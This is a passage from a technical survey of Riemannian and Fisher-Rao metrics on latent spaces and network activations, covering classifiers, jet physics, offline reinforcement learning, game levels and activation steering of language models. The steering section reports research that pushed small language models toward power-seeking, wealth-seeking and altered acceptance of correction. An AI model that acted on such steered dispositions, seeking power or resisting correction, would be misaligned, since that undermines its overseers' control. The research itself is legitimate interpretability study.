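| Ordinary latent steps | 0.41 | 99% | 0.026 | 100% |
| Decoder's metric only | 0.05 | 97% | 0.024 | 93% |
| Decoder and classifier | 0.05 | 97% | 0.022 | 91% |

Nearly all of the gain on the census data came from the decoder's metric, and adding the classifier changed little. On the credit data, all three methods stayed close to the training records. The records have at most 13 features, and the latent space has five dimensions. Pegios and colleagues acknowledge that the variance network would not scale to much larger latent spaces.

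### Why two classes leave one direction

Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds are s = 3a. The general two-class metric is p(1 − p)∇s∇sᵀ, so its matrix here has a single nonzero entry, 9p(1 − p), and a step in the b direction has length zero everywhere. Any two-class metric of this form has rank at most one, because the two class probabilities add up to 1 and only one of them can vary independently.

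Moving along a contour of equal probability therefore adds no length, and all the points on it are at distance zero from each other. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) treats such sets of points as equivalence classes. Only steps in the zero-length direction stay within a class.

Two of the drawings from earlier sections do not work with a degenerate metric. The determinant is zero everywhere, so a map shaded by the magnification factor would be blank, and the indicatrix becomes a pair of parallel lines instead of an ellipse. Shortest paths are also not unique, since all paths between two points along which p rises steadily have the same length, however far they run along the contours.

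With K classes, the metric is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the classifier's scores and p is the vector of class probabilities. Its rank is at most K − 1, so a two-dimensional map needs at least three classes to have a nonzero magnification factor. Grementieri and Fioresi give the same limit for images. For a 784-pixel picture of one of ten digits, the rank is at most nine.

### A decoder and a classifier on one latent space

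A quark or gluon produced in a collision at the Large Hadron Collider turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists train classifiers to tell which particle started a jet, and want to know which jet properties the classifiers rely on. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) attaches a decoder and a classifier to the same two-dimensional VAE latent space. The classifier's metric gives the direction in which the decision changes, and the decoder translates that direction into terms physicists know.

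The training objective is the usual VAE objective plus the classification error, with a smaller weight on the VAE term in the jet experiments. The decoder is Gaussian with a single σ across the latent space, so its Fisher-Rao metric is J_μᵀJ_μ/σ², the plain pullback metric times a constant. Kuntz and colleagues tried letting σ vary, but the model overfitted, and the geometry had different structures after every retraining. With σ constant, neither metric shows which regions lack data.

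Kuntz and colleagues shade the latent space by the Frobenius norm of the metric, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two classes the norm equals p(1 − p)‖∇s‖², so unlike the magnification factor it does not vanish merely because the metric is degenerate. On subsets of the handwritten digits with two, three and four classes, the norm was large along the decision boundaries and small inside each class. Kuntz and colleagues note that, like the magnification factor, the norm depends on the latent coordinates.

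The norm averages over directions, so the paper also draws ellipses whose short axis points in the direction of fastest change. All the ellipses have the same area on the page, and colour shows the true area. According to the paper, the axes scale with the inverse eigenvalues of the metric, whereas the half-axes of an indicatrix scale with the inverse square roots of the eigenvalues. If so, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 would give an ellipse four times as long as it is wide, rather than twice, and the maps would exaggerate the difference between directions.

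### The feature that drives a decision

Let v be the latent direction, with unit length on the plot, that the classifier's metric stretches most. Kuntz and colleagues standardise the features to make their changes comparable, then compute J_μv, the rate at which each decoded feature changes along v. The map colours each point by the feature that changes most and fades the colour where the change is small.

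For example, suppose the log-odds are again 3a, and the decoder produces two standardised features of a digit, an angle 0.8a + 0.1b and a length 0.3a + 0.9b. The direction v runs along a. In that direction the angle changes at a rate of 0.8 and the length at 0.3, so the map shows the angle. The length varies more over the whole plot, but mostly along b, which does not affect the decision.

The result depends on the latent coordinates. If we replace b with b + 2a, the decoder becomes 0.6a + 0.1b for the angle and −1.5a + 0.9b for the length, and the classifier is still 3a. The digits and decisions are unchanged, but the rates are now 0.6 and −1.5, so length is the feature named on the map. A VAE's prior would discourage this slanted layout but not Hauberg's swirl, which shears the plane by an even larger factor at a distance of 1 from the origin.

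Pegios and colleagues' correction would remove this dependence. It follows M⁻¹∇s, where M is the decoder's metric, which is the direction that changes the decision most for a given change in the features. In the example, the angle then changes by 0.62 and the length by −0.07 in both sets of coordinates, up to a common factor, so the angle has the larger change in both maps.

### Alignment between the two metrics

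Kuntz and colleagues also ask whether the decoder and the classifier are sensitive in the same direction. They treat the two matrices as lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

align(z) = Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ / (‖D‖ ‖C‖),

where D is the decoder's metric, C the classifier's, and ‖·‖ the Frobenius norm. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the metrics agree up to a constant factor and 0 if the decoder responds only to steps that leave the decision unchanged.

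A decoder whose indicatrices are circles has no preferred direction, but it still scores 1/√2, about 0.71, against a two-class classifier, so values around 0.7 are not evidence of agreement. Kuntz and colleagues note that the score also changes with the coordinates. In the example with the angle and the length, replacing b with b + 2a raises it from 0.61 to 0.79.

They read near-perfect alignment at a boundary as a sign that the reconstructed features are sufficient for the classification and contain nothing unnecessary. They are right that the features contain nothing unnecessary, because a score near 1 requires a decoder that hardly changes along the boundary. But the features may not be sufficient, since the classifier may rely on something the decoder never reconstructs, as long as it varies in the same latent direction as a reconstructed feature.

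### Ones and sevens

The toy experiment uses 100,000 artificial images of the digits 1 and 7. Kuntz and colleagues drew them so that two features distinguish the classes, the tilt of the upright stroke and the length of the top bar. The tilt averages about 2 degrees for a 1 and 26 for a 7, and the bar averages about 5 pixels for a 1 and 10 for a 7. The encoder receives the whole image, and the decoder reconstructs only the two features.

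In the map of dominant features, tilt changes most along the upper part of the decision boundary and bar length changes most along the lower part. This matches the design of the digits, which allows more than one route from a 7 to a 1. Inside the region of 7s, bar length is the dominant feature almost everywhere, but Kuntz and colleagues warn against reading this as a full explanation. A strongly tilted 7 first gets a shorter bar on its way to the boundary and still has to straighten up before it becomes a 1.

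Alignment was almost perfect near the boundary and failed far from it, where small steps no longer change the classifier's output but still change the decoder's. Features along three geodesics of the classifier's metric followed a similar pattern. On a path that stayed close to the boundary region, the features changed roughly in proportion to the Fisher-Rao distance. With two classes, many paths tie for shortest, so these curves partly depend on which path the solver returned.

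The tilt of the top bar is a third clue in the images. Kuntz and colleagues tilted the bar by 6 to 60 degrees in one direction for every 1, and kept it within a few degrees of level for most 7s. They treat the tilt as a nuisance and do not require the decoder to reconstruct it. A threshold at 6 degrees would sort every 1 and about 98 per cent of the 7s correctly, while the best threshold on the upright stroke gets about 5 per cent of the images wrong. The classifier may well use the tilt wherever the bar is long enough to show it, and that feature could not be identified from the map.

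### Quarks and gluons

For real jet classifiers, Kuntz and colleagues started from ParticleNet Lite, a network that summarises each jet in 64 numbers. The VAE compresses these to two, and its decoder reconstructs eight quantities that physicists already use, such as the number of particles, the spread of the energy around the jet's axis and the share of momentum carried by the leading particle. The jets are simulated, and each one's label is the particle that the simulation started with. These labels are partly a convention, because "quark jet" and "gluon jet" are exactly defined only in the simplest approximation to the theory of the strong force.

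The maps show a single boundary with long ellipses parallel to it, as expected for two classes. Alignment was high over large parts of the latent space. The number of particles was the most important feature overall, but the energy spread and how momentum is shared each mattered most in separate regions. Theory predicts that particle number should dominate, because gluons radiate more strongly than quarks, by a factor of 9/4 in the relevant constants, and so produce jets with more particles.

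Of the three geodesics from the gluon side to the quark side, one joined the average gluon jet to the average quark jet, and along it the number of particles changed almost in proportion to the Fisher-Rao distance. The other two passed through sparsely populated regions, where only a few features changed much in the direction of the decision. The decoder has the least data in those regions, and the metric does not reflect this.

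Agreement with known physics is a useful check, but the method is meant for cases where the answer is unknown, and it did badly in one test of that kind. Kuntz and colleagues replaced the eight quantities with about 1,000 energy flow polynomials, a systematic set of measurements that together describe a jet's energy pattern. The maps of dominant features from two random seeds were drastically different. Many of the polynomials are strongly correlated, so several change at almost the same rate, and small differences in training determine which changes fastest. Some of the eight hand-picked quantities are also related, so comparing their maps across seeds would show how reliable the colours are.

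### Three kinds of jet

The three-class experiment separates ordinary quark and gluon jets from the jets of two heavy particles, the Z boson and the top quark. An ordinary jet has one core of energy, a Z boson's decay produces two, and a top quark's produces three. The decoder reconstructs the jet's mass and two ratios, τ₂₁ and τ₃₂. A low τ₂₁ means two cores describe the jet much better than one, and a low τ₃₂ means three describe it much better than two.

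With three classes, the metric can be nonzero in two directions. In a comparable plot of digits, its determinant was nonzero almost everywhere in the boundary region and zero along one thin line. On that line, all the class probabilities change in the same latent direction, so the function from latent points to probabilities has a crease there.

The dominant features again match the physics. τ₂₁ changes most between ordinary jets and Z jets, and τ₃₂ changes most between Z jets and top jets. Kuntz and colleagues report that the latent layout looked different after every training run, while the learned geometry stayed the same.

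The geodesic from Z jets to top jets left the region containing data before crossing the boundary, and Kuntz and colleagues caution that the jets decoded there may be unphysical. Like the mean-only metric of a decoder, a classifier's metric can assign short lengths to paths through empty regions.

The distances between the average jets of the three classes were 3.0 between Z and top, 2.4 between Z and ordinary jets, and 3.0 between top and ordinary jets. For two classes alone, a distance of 3.0 corresponds to a classifier that is 99.9 per cent sure at both ends, and 2.4 to one that is about 97 per cent sure. The Fisher-Rao distance between any two sets of class probabilities is at most π, and the shortest latent path can exceed this only if the map lacks the direct route. Well-separated classes are therefore all about 3 apart, however different they are.

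Kuntz and colleagues asked whether a top jet must become Z-like before it can become an ordinary jet. If the classes lay in a row, the distance from top to ordinary jets would be about 5.4. The measured distance of 3.0 is evidence against a row, but because of the ceiling it does not establish that top jets resemble ordinary jets as closely as they resemble Z jets.

### Skewness and nonmetricity

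The norm, the dominant feature and the alignment score all depend on the latent coordinates, so Kuntz and colleagues propose four numbers that do not. They derive these from the Amari-Chentsov tensor, a third-order relative of the Fisher metric. The tensor averages the product of three slopes of the log-probability, whereas the metric averages the product of two. It measures how lopsided the distribution is, and it is zero for a Gaussian decoder with constant σ.

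The tensor also describes how a step's length changes as it moves across the map. A step of 0.1 in log-odds has a Fisher-Rao length of 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.9. A step of 0.01 in probability has lengths of 0.020 and 0.033 at the same two points. Keeping a step's size fixed in either log-odds or probability is a sensible way to carry it across the map, but neither preserves its Fisher-Rao length. Physicists call this change in length nonmetricity, a term from alternative formulations of general relativity.

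The first of the four numbers, C₁, is the tensor multiplied by itself, with the inverse metric used to cancel the units. For two classes it works out as

C₁ = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)),

the squared skewness of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 0 at the boundary, 7.1 at p = 0.9 and 97 at p = 0.99. On the quark-gluon map, C₁ accordingly has its minimum near the boundary and rises towards the interior of each class, the reverse of the norm. The formula contains only p, so for two classes a map of C₁ is the map of class probabilities in other colours. C₂ and C₃, built from parts of the same tensor, are then fixed multiples of C₁.

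With three classes, C₁ follows the boundaries less clearly. At a point where two classes have probabilities of 49.5 per cent each and the third has 1 per cent, C₁ is again 97, although the point is exactly on a boundary. C₁ is large wherever the classifier gives at least one class a probability near zero.

The fourth number, C₄ = (C₁ − C₂)/4, equals the ordinary curvature of the classifier's geometry. It is zero for two classes and ½ for three classes wherever the metric has full rank. The three-class value is ½ because replacing each probability p with 2√p turns the Fisher-Rao metric into ordinary distance on a sphere of radius 2, whose scalar curvature is ½. Kuntz and colleagues found zero for three classes as well as for two, and concluded that classifiers store information in nonmetricity and not in curvature.

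A likely cause of the discrepancy is the numerical inverse. Kuntz and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores eigenvalues it treats as zero. If it dropped the smaller eigenvalue, the three-class metric would behave like a two-class one and C₄ would be zero. The same error would explain why they found C₃ to be zero in a region on one boundary, although the exact value for three classes is never below 2. In either case, C₄ depends only on the number of classes, so it carries no information about a particular classifier.

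### Distance from recorded experience

All four numbers depend only on class probabilities, so, like the norm, they do not reflect missing data. Two earlier studies used a metric specifically to keep a system away from regions where its model was unreliable.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) deals with agents that learn only from recorded experience. Such an agent often practises inside a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Where the recordings are sparse, the model's errors can make actions look better than they are, and the agent learns to exploit those errors. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model seems unreliable.

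Their method, GELATO, encodes each state and action as a latent point. A forward model moves this point to a distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and several decoders translate the result into a predicted next state. The expected metric is

M = J_μᵀ G J_μ + J_σᵀ diag(G) J_σ,

where G averages the decoders' own expected metrics and diag(G) keeps only its diagonal. The spread σ represents noise uncertainty, and the ensemble of decoders is meant to capture model uncertainty. As in other ensembles, the average misses a disagreement that stays constant across a region. GELATO doesn't rely on the metric's local value, however. Its penalty is the average geodesic distance to the nearest recorded points, five of them in the main setting.

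A small test used a grid of 15 × 15 squares divided into four rooms. The two-dimensional latent points formed four clusters joined by narrow passages, and the magnification factor was low near the points and high elsewhere. Geodesic distances reflected the route an agent would have to walk through the passages. Grid coordinates put squares on opposite sides of a wall close together, and straight lines in the latent space did not capture walking distances well either.

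GELATO's geodesic penalty scored higher than the same penalty with straight-line latent distances on eight of nine datasets from simulated robots. It also beat MOPO, an earlier method whose penalty comes from an ensemble, on seven. Many margins are small compared with the variation between the five seeds. For example, with data from a half-trained walking robot, GELATO scored 1,269 (standard deviation 549) and MOPO scored 518 (standard deviation 560). On one mixture of expert and mediocre data, GELATO scored 574, while imitating the recordings scored 3,907.

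The advantage was clearer in simulated driving, where straight-line latent distances did distinctly worse. Tennenholtz and Mannor suggest that the latent spaces are nearly flat for the robots but not for the driving tasks. The method ran about five times slower than a penalty based on the decoder's variance. Its metric still measures predicted states, and for future work they propose pulling back rewards or estimates of future reward, which would tie the metric more closely to decisions.

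### Making unplayable levels expensive

In *Mario Plays on a Manifold*, González-Duque, Palm and colleagues (2022) wanted to move through a latent space of video game levels while avoiding unplayable ones. They trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on pieces of *Super Mario Bros* and rooms from *The Legend of Zelda*. A program tried to play the Mario levels decoded from a grid of 50 × 50 latent points, and a set of rules checked the Zelda rooms. The unplayable levels formed patches in the latent space.

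The decoder was then altered near the patches, where the spread of the scores from which it picks each tile rises to 100,000. Neighbouring latent points there decode to unrelated noise, so the pullback metric is very large. Away from the patches, the decoder works as trained. High magnification on this map therefore means "not playable". That meaning was built in by hand, as it was when Arvanitidis and colleagues used an ambient metric that penalised blond hair.

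Random walks that used the metric directly tended to get stuck, so González-Duque and colleagues used it as a mask instead. They kept only the points on a finer grid where the logarithm of the metric's determinant was below average, and searched for paths among those. The noise depends only on the distance to the nearest unplayable point, so a cut-off on that distance would probably have kept much the same points.

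The table gives the share of playable levels along the paths and the variety of the levels on random walks, measured as the average share of tiles that differ between two levels:

| Game and method | Playable, between two levels | Playable, random walk | Variety, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, metric-based graph | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.121 |
| Mario, steps towards playable levels | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.138 |
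| Mario, ordinary random steps | 0.949 | 0.773 | 0.240 |
| Zelda, metric-based graph | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| Zelda, steps towards playable levels | 0.916 | 0.874 | 0.213 |
| Zelda, ordinary random steps | 0.896 | 0.567 | 0.261 |

Both baselines use straight lines between two levels, so the small differences between their scores in that column indicate the size of the sampling noise. The graph's gain is about ten times as large as those differences for Mario and at least twice as large for Zelda. The random walks gained more but lost variety, most of all in Zelda, where the playable regions are connected by narrow passages or not at all. The Zelda figures come from only four of ten trained models, because the others failed to learn the structure of the data.

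The same method works for other requirements. When González-Duque and colleagues restricted the map to levels where Mario has to jump, 99 per cent of the levels on the resulting paths between two points met the condition, compared with 90 per cent along straight lines. They warn that the results depend on hand-set constants, such as the width of the noisy zone and the cut-off for the graph. A coarse grid finds the unplayable patches only if playability varies smoothly over the latent space, which training does not guarantee.

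## Metrics on the hidden activations of trained networks, 2025 to 2026

Autoencoders are designed to have a latent space, but other large networks also produce one. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces 4,096 of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

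A pullback metric measures steps at the start of a function by the changes they cause at its end. A trained network offers several functions to choose from, so it has several metrics:

| Function | Where the steps are | What measures them |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder trained afterwards on the activations | a small added latent space | change in the activations |
| The rest of the network after some layer | the activations | change in the network's output |
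| The network up to some layer | the inputs | change in the activations |

### Steering along curves

Steering can change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In the common linear version, the vector is a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two kinds of response, such as power-seeking and modest ones. This method treats the activation space as flat, an assumption that *Curveball Steering* tested.

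The team trained several VAEs on the activations of one layer, using thousands of responses per concept, and averaged the decoders' pullback metrics. For 500 random pairs of points, they divided the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance in the latent space. The ratio was often far above 1 and differed between concepts, which the team took as evidence that the activation space is not flat.

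The ratio does not support that conclusion, because its numerator is in activation units and its denominator is in latent units. For example, the decoder f(z) = 10z is flat, but its ratio is 10 for every pair. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would fix this. The averaging is also questionable because these VAEs were trained independently, unlike the ensembles in the section on retraining, which share one encoder. The same latent position can therefore stand for different activations in each VAE.

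The steering uses polynomial kernel PCA rather than the metric. This kind of PCA amounts to ordinary PCA with products of activation values as extra coordinates. A straight step in those coordinates becomes a curved path in the activations. The method moves the current activation in the direction from one class average to the other, maps it approximately back to the original activation space and restores the part that the new coordinates can't represent.

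The team compared this with linear steering on two small language models. For the first four rows, the numbers are the rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. For the others, they are the rise in a score out of 100 from a language model acting as judge:

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
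| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering was stronger than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviour. On tone it was stronger in three, weaker in four and equal in one. There is better evidence that curvature matters from artificial data consisting of two classes of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. The two methods did about equally well on large spheres, but on small, strongly curved ones linear steering pushed points about three times as far off the surface. It is unclear whether this also happens in the language models, because the distortion ratio is not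 a sound measure of curvature.

### A metric from the model's answers

Steering aims to change a model's output, so a metric pulled back from the output suits it better. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) set out such a metric in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about days, months, letters and ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a ring with the days in calendar order.

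Steering along the ring moved the model's answer through the days in order, while steering along a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days. Across the four tasks, outputs along the fitted curves stayed 2.8 times closer, on average, to the model's normal outputs.

The output metric is

M(h) = J_FᵀJ_F + εI,

where F maps the activation h to the square roots of the answer probabilities. For small steps, distances between these square roots are proportional to the Fisher-Rao length, so this is the classifier metric of the previous section with a language model as the classifier. With seven days and one class for all other answers, only seven of the 4,096 directions can change the output. The small constant ε gives the remaining directions some length.

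*FishBack* (2026) uses a metric of this kind, based on the model's next-token probabilities, to choose a single steering direction instead of a path. It multiplies a concept's direction by M⁻¹, where M is the metric's matrix, much as Pegios and colleagues corrected their search for counterfactuals. Setting M to the identity gives ordinary linear steering.

### A cheaper stand-in

Computing J_F requires differentiating through the rest of the language model at every point on a path. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replace F with a small encoder adapted from GAGA, the method used on cells in an earlier section. They train the encoder so that straight-line distances between encoded activations match the distances between the model's answer probabilities. The encoder's Jacobian then gives a metric on the full 4,096-dimensional activation space. Training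 requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but unlike fitting the ring, it doesn't require the correct answer to each question or the order of the days.

They trained on about 1,000 prompts per task. The weekday set consists of only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings. For the weekday task, they also computed the exact metric. Geodesics under the exact and stand-in metrics scored the same on every measure and differed by only 0.2 per cent of the distance between their endpoints. The stand-in took about 30 seconds per path, compared with three minutes for the exact metric.

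This agreement would strongly support the stand-in if the paths were clearly curved, but nearly straight paths would agree under almost any two metrics. Comparing the paths with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would show whether they are curved, and Oozeer and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

Their main results compare geodesics under the learned metric with a straight line and the fitted curve. The first three columns of numbers measure how far the outputs along a path stray from the model's normal outputs, where lower is better. The last two give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path:

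| Task (number of answers) | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned metric | Target: either baseline | Target: learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned metric gave the most natural outputs on the two tasks with few possible answers and the least natural on the other two, letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines' outputs look natural on letters and ages partly because the baselines barely change the model's behaviour.

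The comparison does not isolate the effect of the metric, because the baselines replaced only a 64-dimensional part of each activation and kept the rest from the original prompt, while the new method replaced all of it. Every path ends at the average activation for the target answer, so the higher target probabilities must come from replacing more of the activation, not from the route. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64-dimensional part, none of the 22 versions steered the model better than a straight line did.

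The baselines also did much worse than in the earlier work. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the fitted curve clearly outperformed the straight line on the same tasks at the same layer, but in the rerun it did no better. On the weekday task, a day name was the model's top answer at only 4 to 5 per cent of the points along either baseline path. The rerun used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may partly explain the difference.

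### Seven days or a ring

Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering, not that the activations lie on a true smooth surface. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between the days on the ring represent anything.

They altered the activations at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. On a plane containing the ring, they mapped the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J between the two layers, which is the square root of the trace of the pullback metric JᵀJ. The norm is low in seven regions, one around each day, that extend inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes, and it is much higher between them. Moving around the ring at constant speed therefore changes the activations at layer 28 in steps, with little change near a day and rapid change between days.

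Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother response, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the few remaining layers translating activations fairly directly into answers. Both steering studies on these tasks intervened at layer 28, so their smooth transitions are weak evidence of a continuous ring inside the model.

Time of day and uncertainty between two days also failed to explain the space between days on the ring. Moving activations halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicts for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations inwards along a spoke instead of around the ring. Gupta and colleagues also took tens of thousands of snippets of web text that end in a day name and removed the shift that each context adds to all seven days alike, after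 which the activations formed seven clusters.

The case against a continuous ring has limits. Weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Low sensitivity has also not been shown to indicate that activations are normal for the model.

The pullback metric measures the network's actual response to a small change at a given activation, including activations that no text produces. A geodesic can therefore be useful for steering even if it passes through states that represent nothing in the model. On the weekday ring, the metric revealed seven separate states that a smooth curve through the averages had hidden.

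### From inputs to hidden layers

The metric can also be defined on a network's inputs, so that a step is long if it changes the hidden activations a lot. This requires no extra decoder, and if the inputs vary in only one or two known ways, the whole metric can be shown on a plot.

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, start with a network of three hidden neurons that classifies points on a circle as upper or lower half. The input is an angle, so the metric is a single number at each point. After training, this number was largest around the two points where the class changes. An untrained network showed no such pattern.

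A single neuron with output tanh(3 sin θ) shows how this happens. As θ goes from −90 to 90 degrees, the output rises by 1.99, and 1.81 of that rise occurs between −30 and 30 degrees. The middle third of the half circle, around the class boundary at zero, therefore contains 91 per cent of the length.

Pellegrino and Chadwick extend the metric to recurrent networks. These networks receive inputs over time, so the metric changes too. In one task, a context signal determines which of two inputs matters. Over time, the network compressed differences in the irrelevant input.

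*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) studies a network whose input is a pair of angles. Each angle counts as "on" in one half of its circle, and the network has to combine the two, for example by answering yes only if both are on. The metric measured in the hidden layer stretched the input space near the lines where either angle switches on or off. The metric measured at the output stretched it only where the answer changes. In the example, switching the first angle while the second is off does not change the answer, so the output metric does not stretch the space there. A band of high magnification in a hidden layer can therefore mark a distinction that does not affect the final answer at that point.

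The task also doesn't determine the geometry. Networks with one and two hidden layers solved a similar problem about equally well, but with different metrics. Networks that started with small weights developed a structured geometry and gave correct answers on a part of the input space held out from training, while those that started with large weights did not generalise to it.

### From image features to a task

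A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) measures a step in these features by how much it changes the output of a task network, which may estimate the depth of each pixel, find the camera's position or produce a summary of the image. Like the language models' output metric, this metric uses the map from the features forward to the output.

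The main difficulty is the metric's size. A typical model has 257 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 197,376 in all, so the metric at a single image has about 39 billion entries. Bond and colleagues avoid building it by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by J and Jᵀ to find the few directions that change the output most. They then calculate what share of the total sensitivity these directions account for.

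The share of the sensitivity held by the strongest directions depends strongly on the task. The strongest 20 held 97 per cent for one depth network but only 33 per cent for the summary token of the image model DINOv2. For camera position they held practically all of it, because that output has only nine numbers. The sensitive directions involve a few tokens in DINOv2 but are spread evenly over all of them in the first depth network. When they are spread evenly, scoring each token separately loses most of the information.

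Bond and colleagues tested the metric by deleting the tokens it ranks as least important, to save computation. With half the tokens deleted, depth error rose by 3.08, compared with 4.09 for a standard method based on token similarity and 3.29 for random deletion. The rise was 25 per cent smaller than with the standard method but only 6 per cent smaller than with random deletion. With 5 per cent of the tokens deleted, the metric did worst of the three. For DINOv2's summary token, it did best at every level, with an error of 2.09 against 3.44 for random choice when half the tokens were merged. Such a metric is useful even if the features don't lie on a smooth surface, and Bond and colleagues don't assume that they do.

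### How far a local metric reaches

Every map in these studies describes infinitesimal steps, but steering and reading a plot both involve larger ones. *Beyond Local Linearity* measures how quickly the local description fails. It looks at image encoders, with a map from the pixels to the features, and computes

r(η) = average of ‖Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)‖² / average of η²‖Ju‖²,

where Φ is the encoder, x an image, J the encoder's Jacobian at x, η the size of the step and u a random direction of length one. The numerator is the actual squared change in the features, and the denominator is the change that the metric JᵀJ predicts. A ratio of 1 means that they agree in size, and a ratio of 4 means that the features moved about twice as far as predicted.

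The team measured the ratio at 17 step sizes, from 0.01 to 100, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a step of 100 changes each value by about 0.26 on average. For every trained encoder, the ratio stayed near 1 for small steps, then rose to a peak and fell. Untrained encoders had no comparable peak. A network trained on shuffled labels didn't develop one either, although it had memorised 89.5 per cent of them, so fitting the training data is not enough to produce the peak.

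The two-class classifier from the previous section can produce the same shape. At z = 4 it gives class 1 a probability of 0.98, and the metric is small. The table averages over steps to the left and to the right:

| Step size | Ratio of actual to predicted squared change |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.15 |

A step of 6 to the left from z = 4 crosses the decision boundary and changes the probability by 0.86, while the metric at z = 4 predicts a change of 0.11. The predicted change keeps growing with the size of the step, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. This example is only an illustration, since the study does not establish what causes the peak in image encoders.

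A pale area on a magnification map can therefore lie next to a steep one, and its shade is accurate only for short steps. For example, training against adversarial changes cut the predicted squared change by a factor of about 2,000 and moved the peak to steps 10 to 30 times as large. Geodesic lengths are more reliable because they are computed from the metric at each of many short steps.

The study's random directions also lead away from natural images, so its plateau may differ from the one along the data. On a two-dimensional autoencoder plot, one can easily check the metric in the relevant directions by decoding pairs of neighbouring points and comparing the actual change in output with the metric's prediction. An indicatrix should be drawn no larger than the distance over which the predicted and actual changes agree.

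### Showing a metric in thousands of dimensions

A plot of a two-dimensional latent space can show the whole metric, since three numbers describe it at each point. At one activation of Llama-3.1-8B, a metric has about 8.4 million independent entries. One can still pick a plane, write its two axes as the columns of a matrix U, and draw the ellipse and magnification factor of the 2 × 2 matrix UᵀMU, where M is the metric. But the drawing describes only steps within the plane. The true geodesic may leave the plane, so it may be shorter than any path within it.

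In the activations for phrases such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Someone looking only at that plane would conclude that the model hardly represents the time of day, but moving the activations off the plane changed the hour it predicted.

Choosing the two most sensitive directions does not solve the problem, because they can differ from one activation to the next. Even at a single activation, the plane they span may contain little of the total sensitivity. For DINOv2's summary token, the top 20 directions held only a third of the sensitivity, so the top two must hold less. The caption of any such plot could use Bond and colleagues' measure to report the share of the metric's trace that the plane contains.

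Other displays don't keep the plane's coordinates. Gupta and colleagues mapped the trace, which includes sensitivity in every direction but can't show which direction matters. Wurgaft and colleagues computed distances between all pairs of answers along their fitted curves, then arranged the answers on a page to match those distances. The layout shows how far apart the answers are, but the white space between them has no meaning, as with t-SNE.

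In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measure the distance to a classifier's decision boundary, and the boundary's curvature, in image space without projection. They repeat the measurements in subspaces of increasing size to show a trend across dimensions instead of a picture of one plane. The distances and curvatures depended much more on how a network was trained than on its architecture or accuracy.
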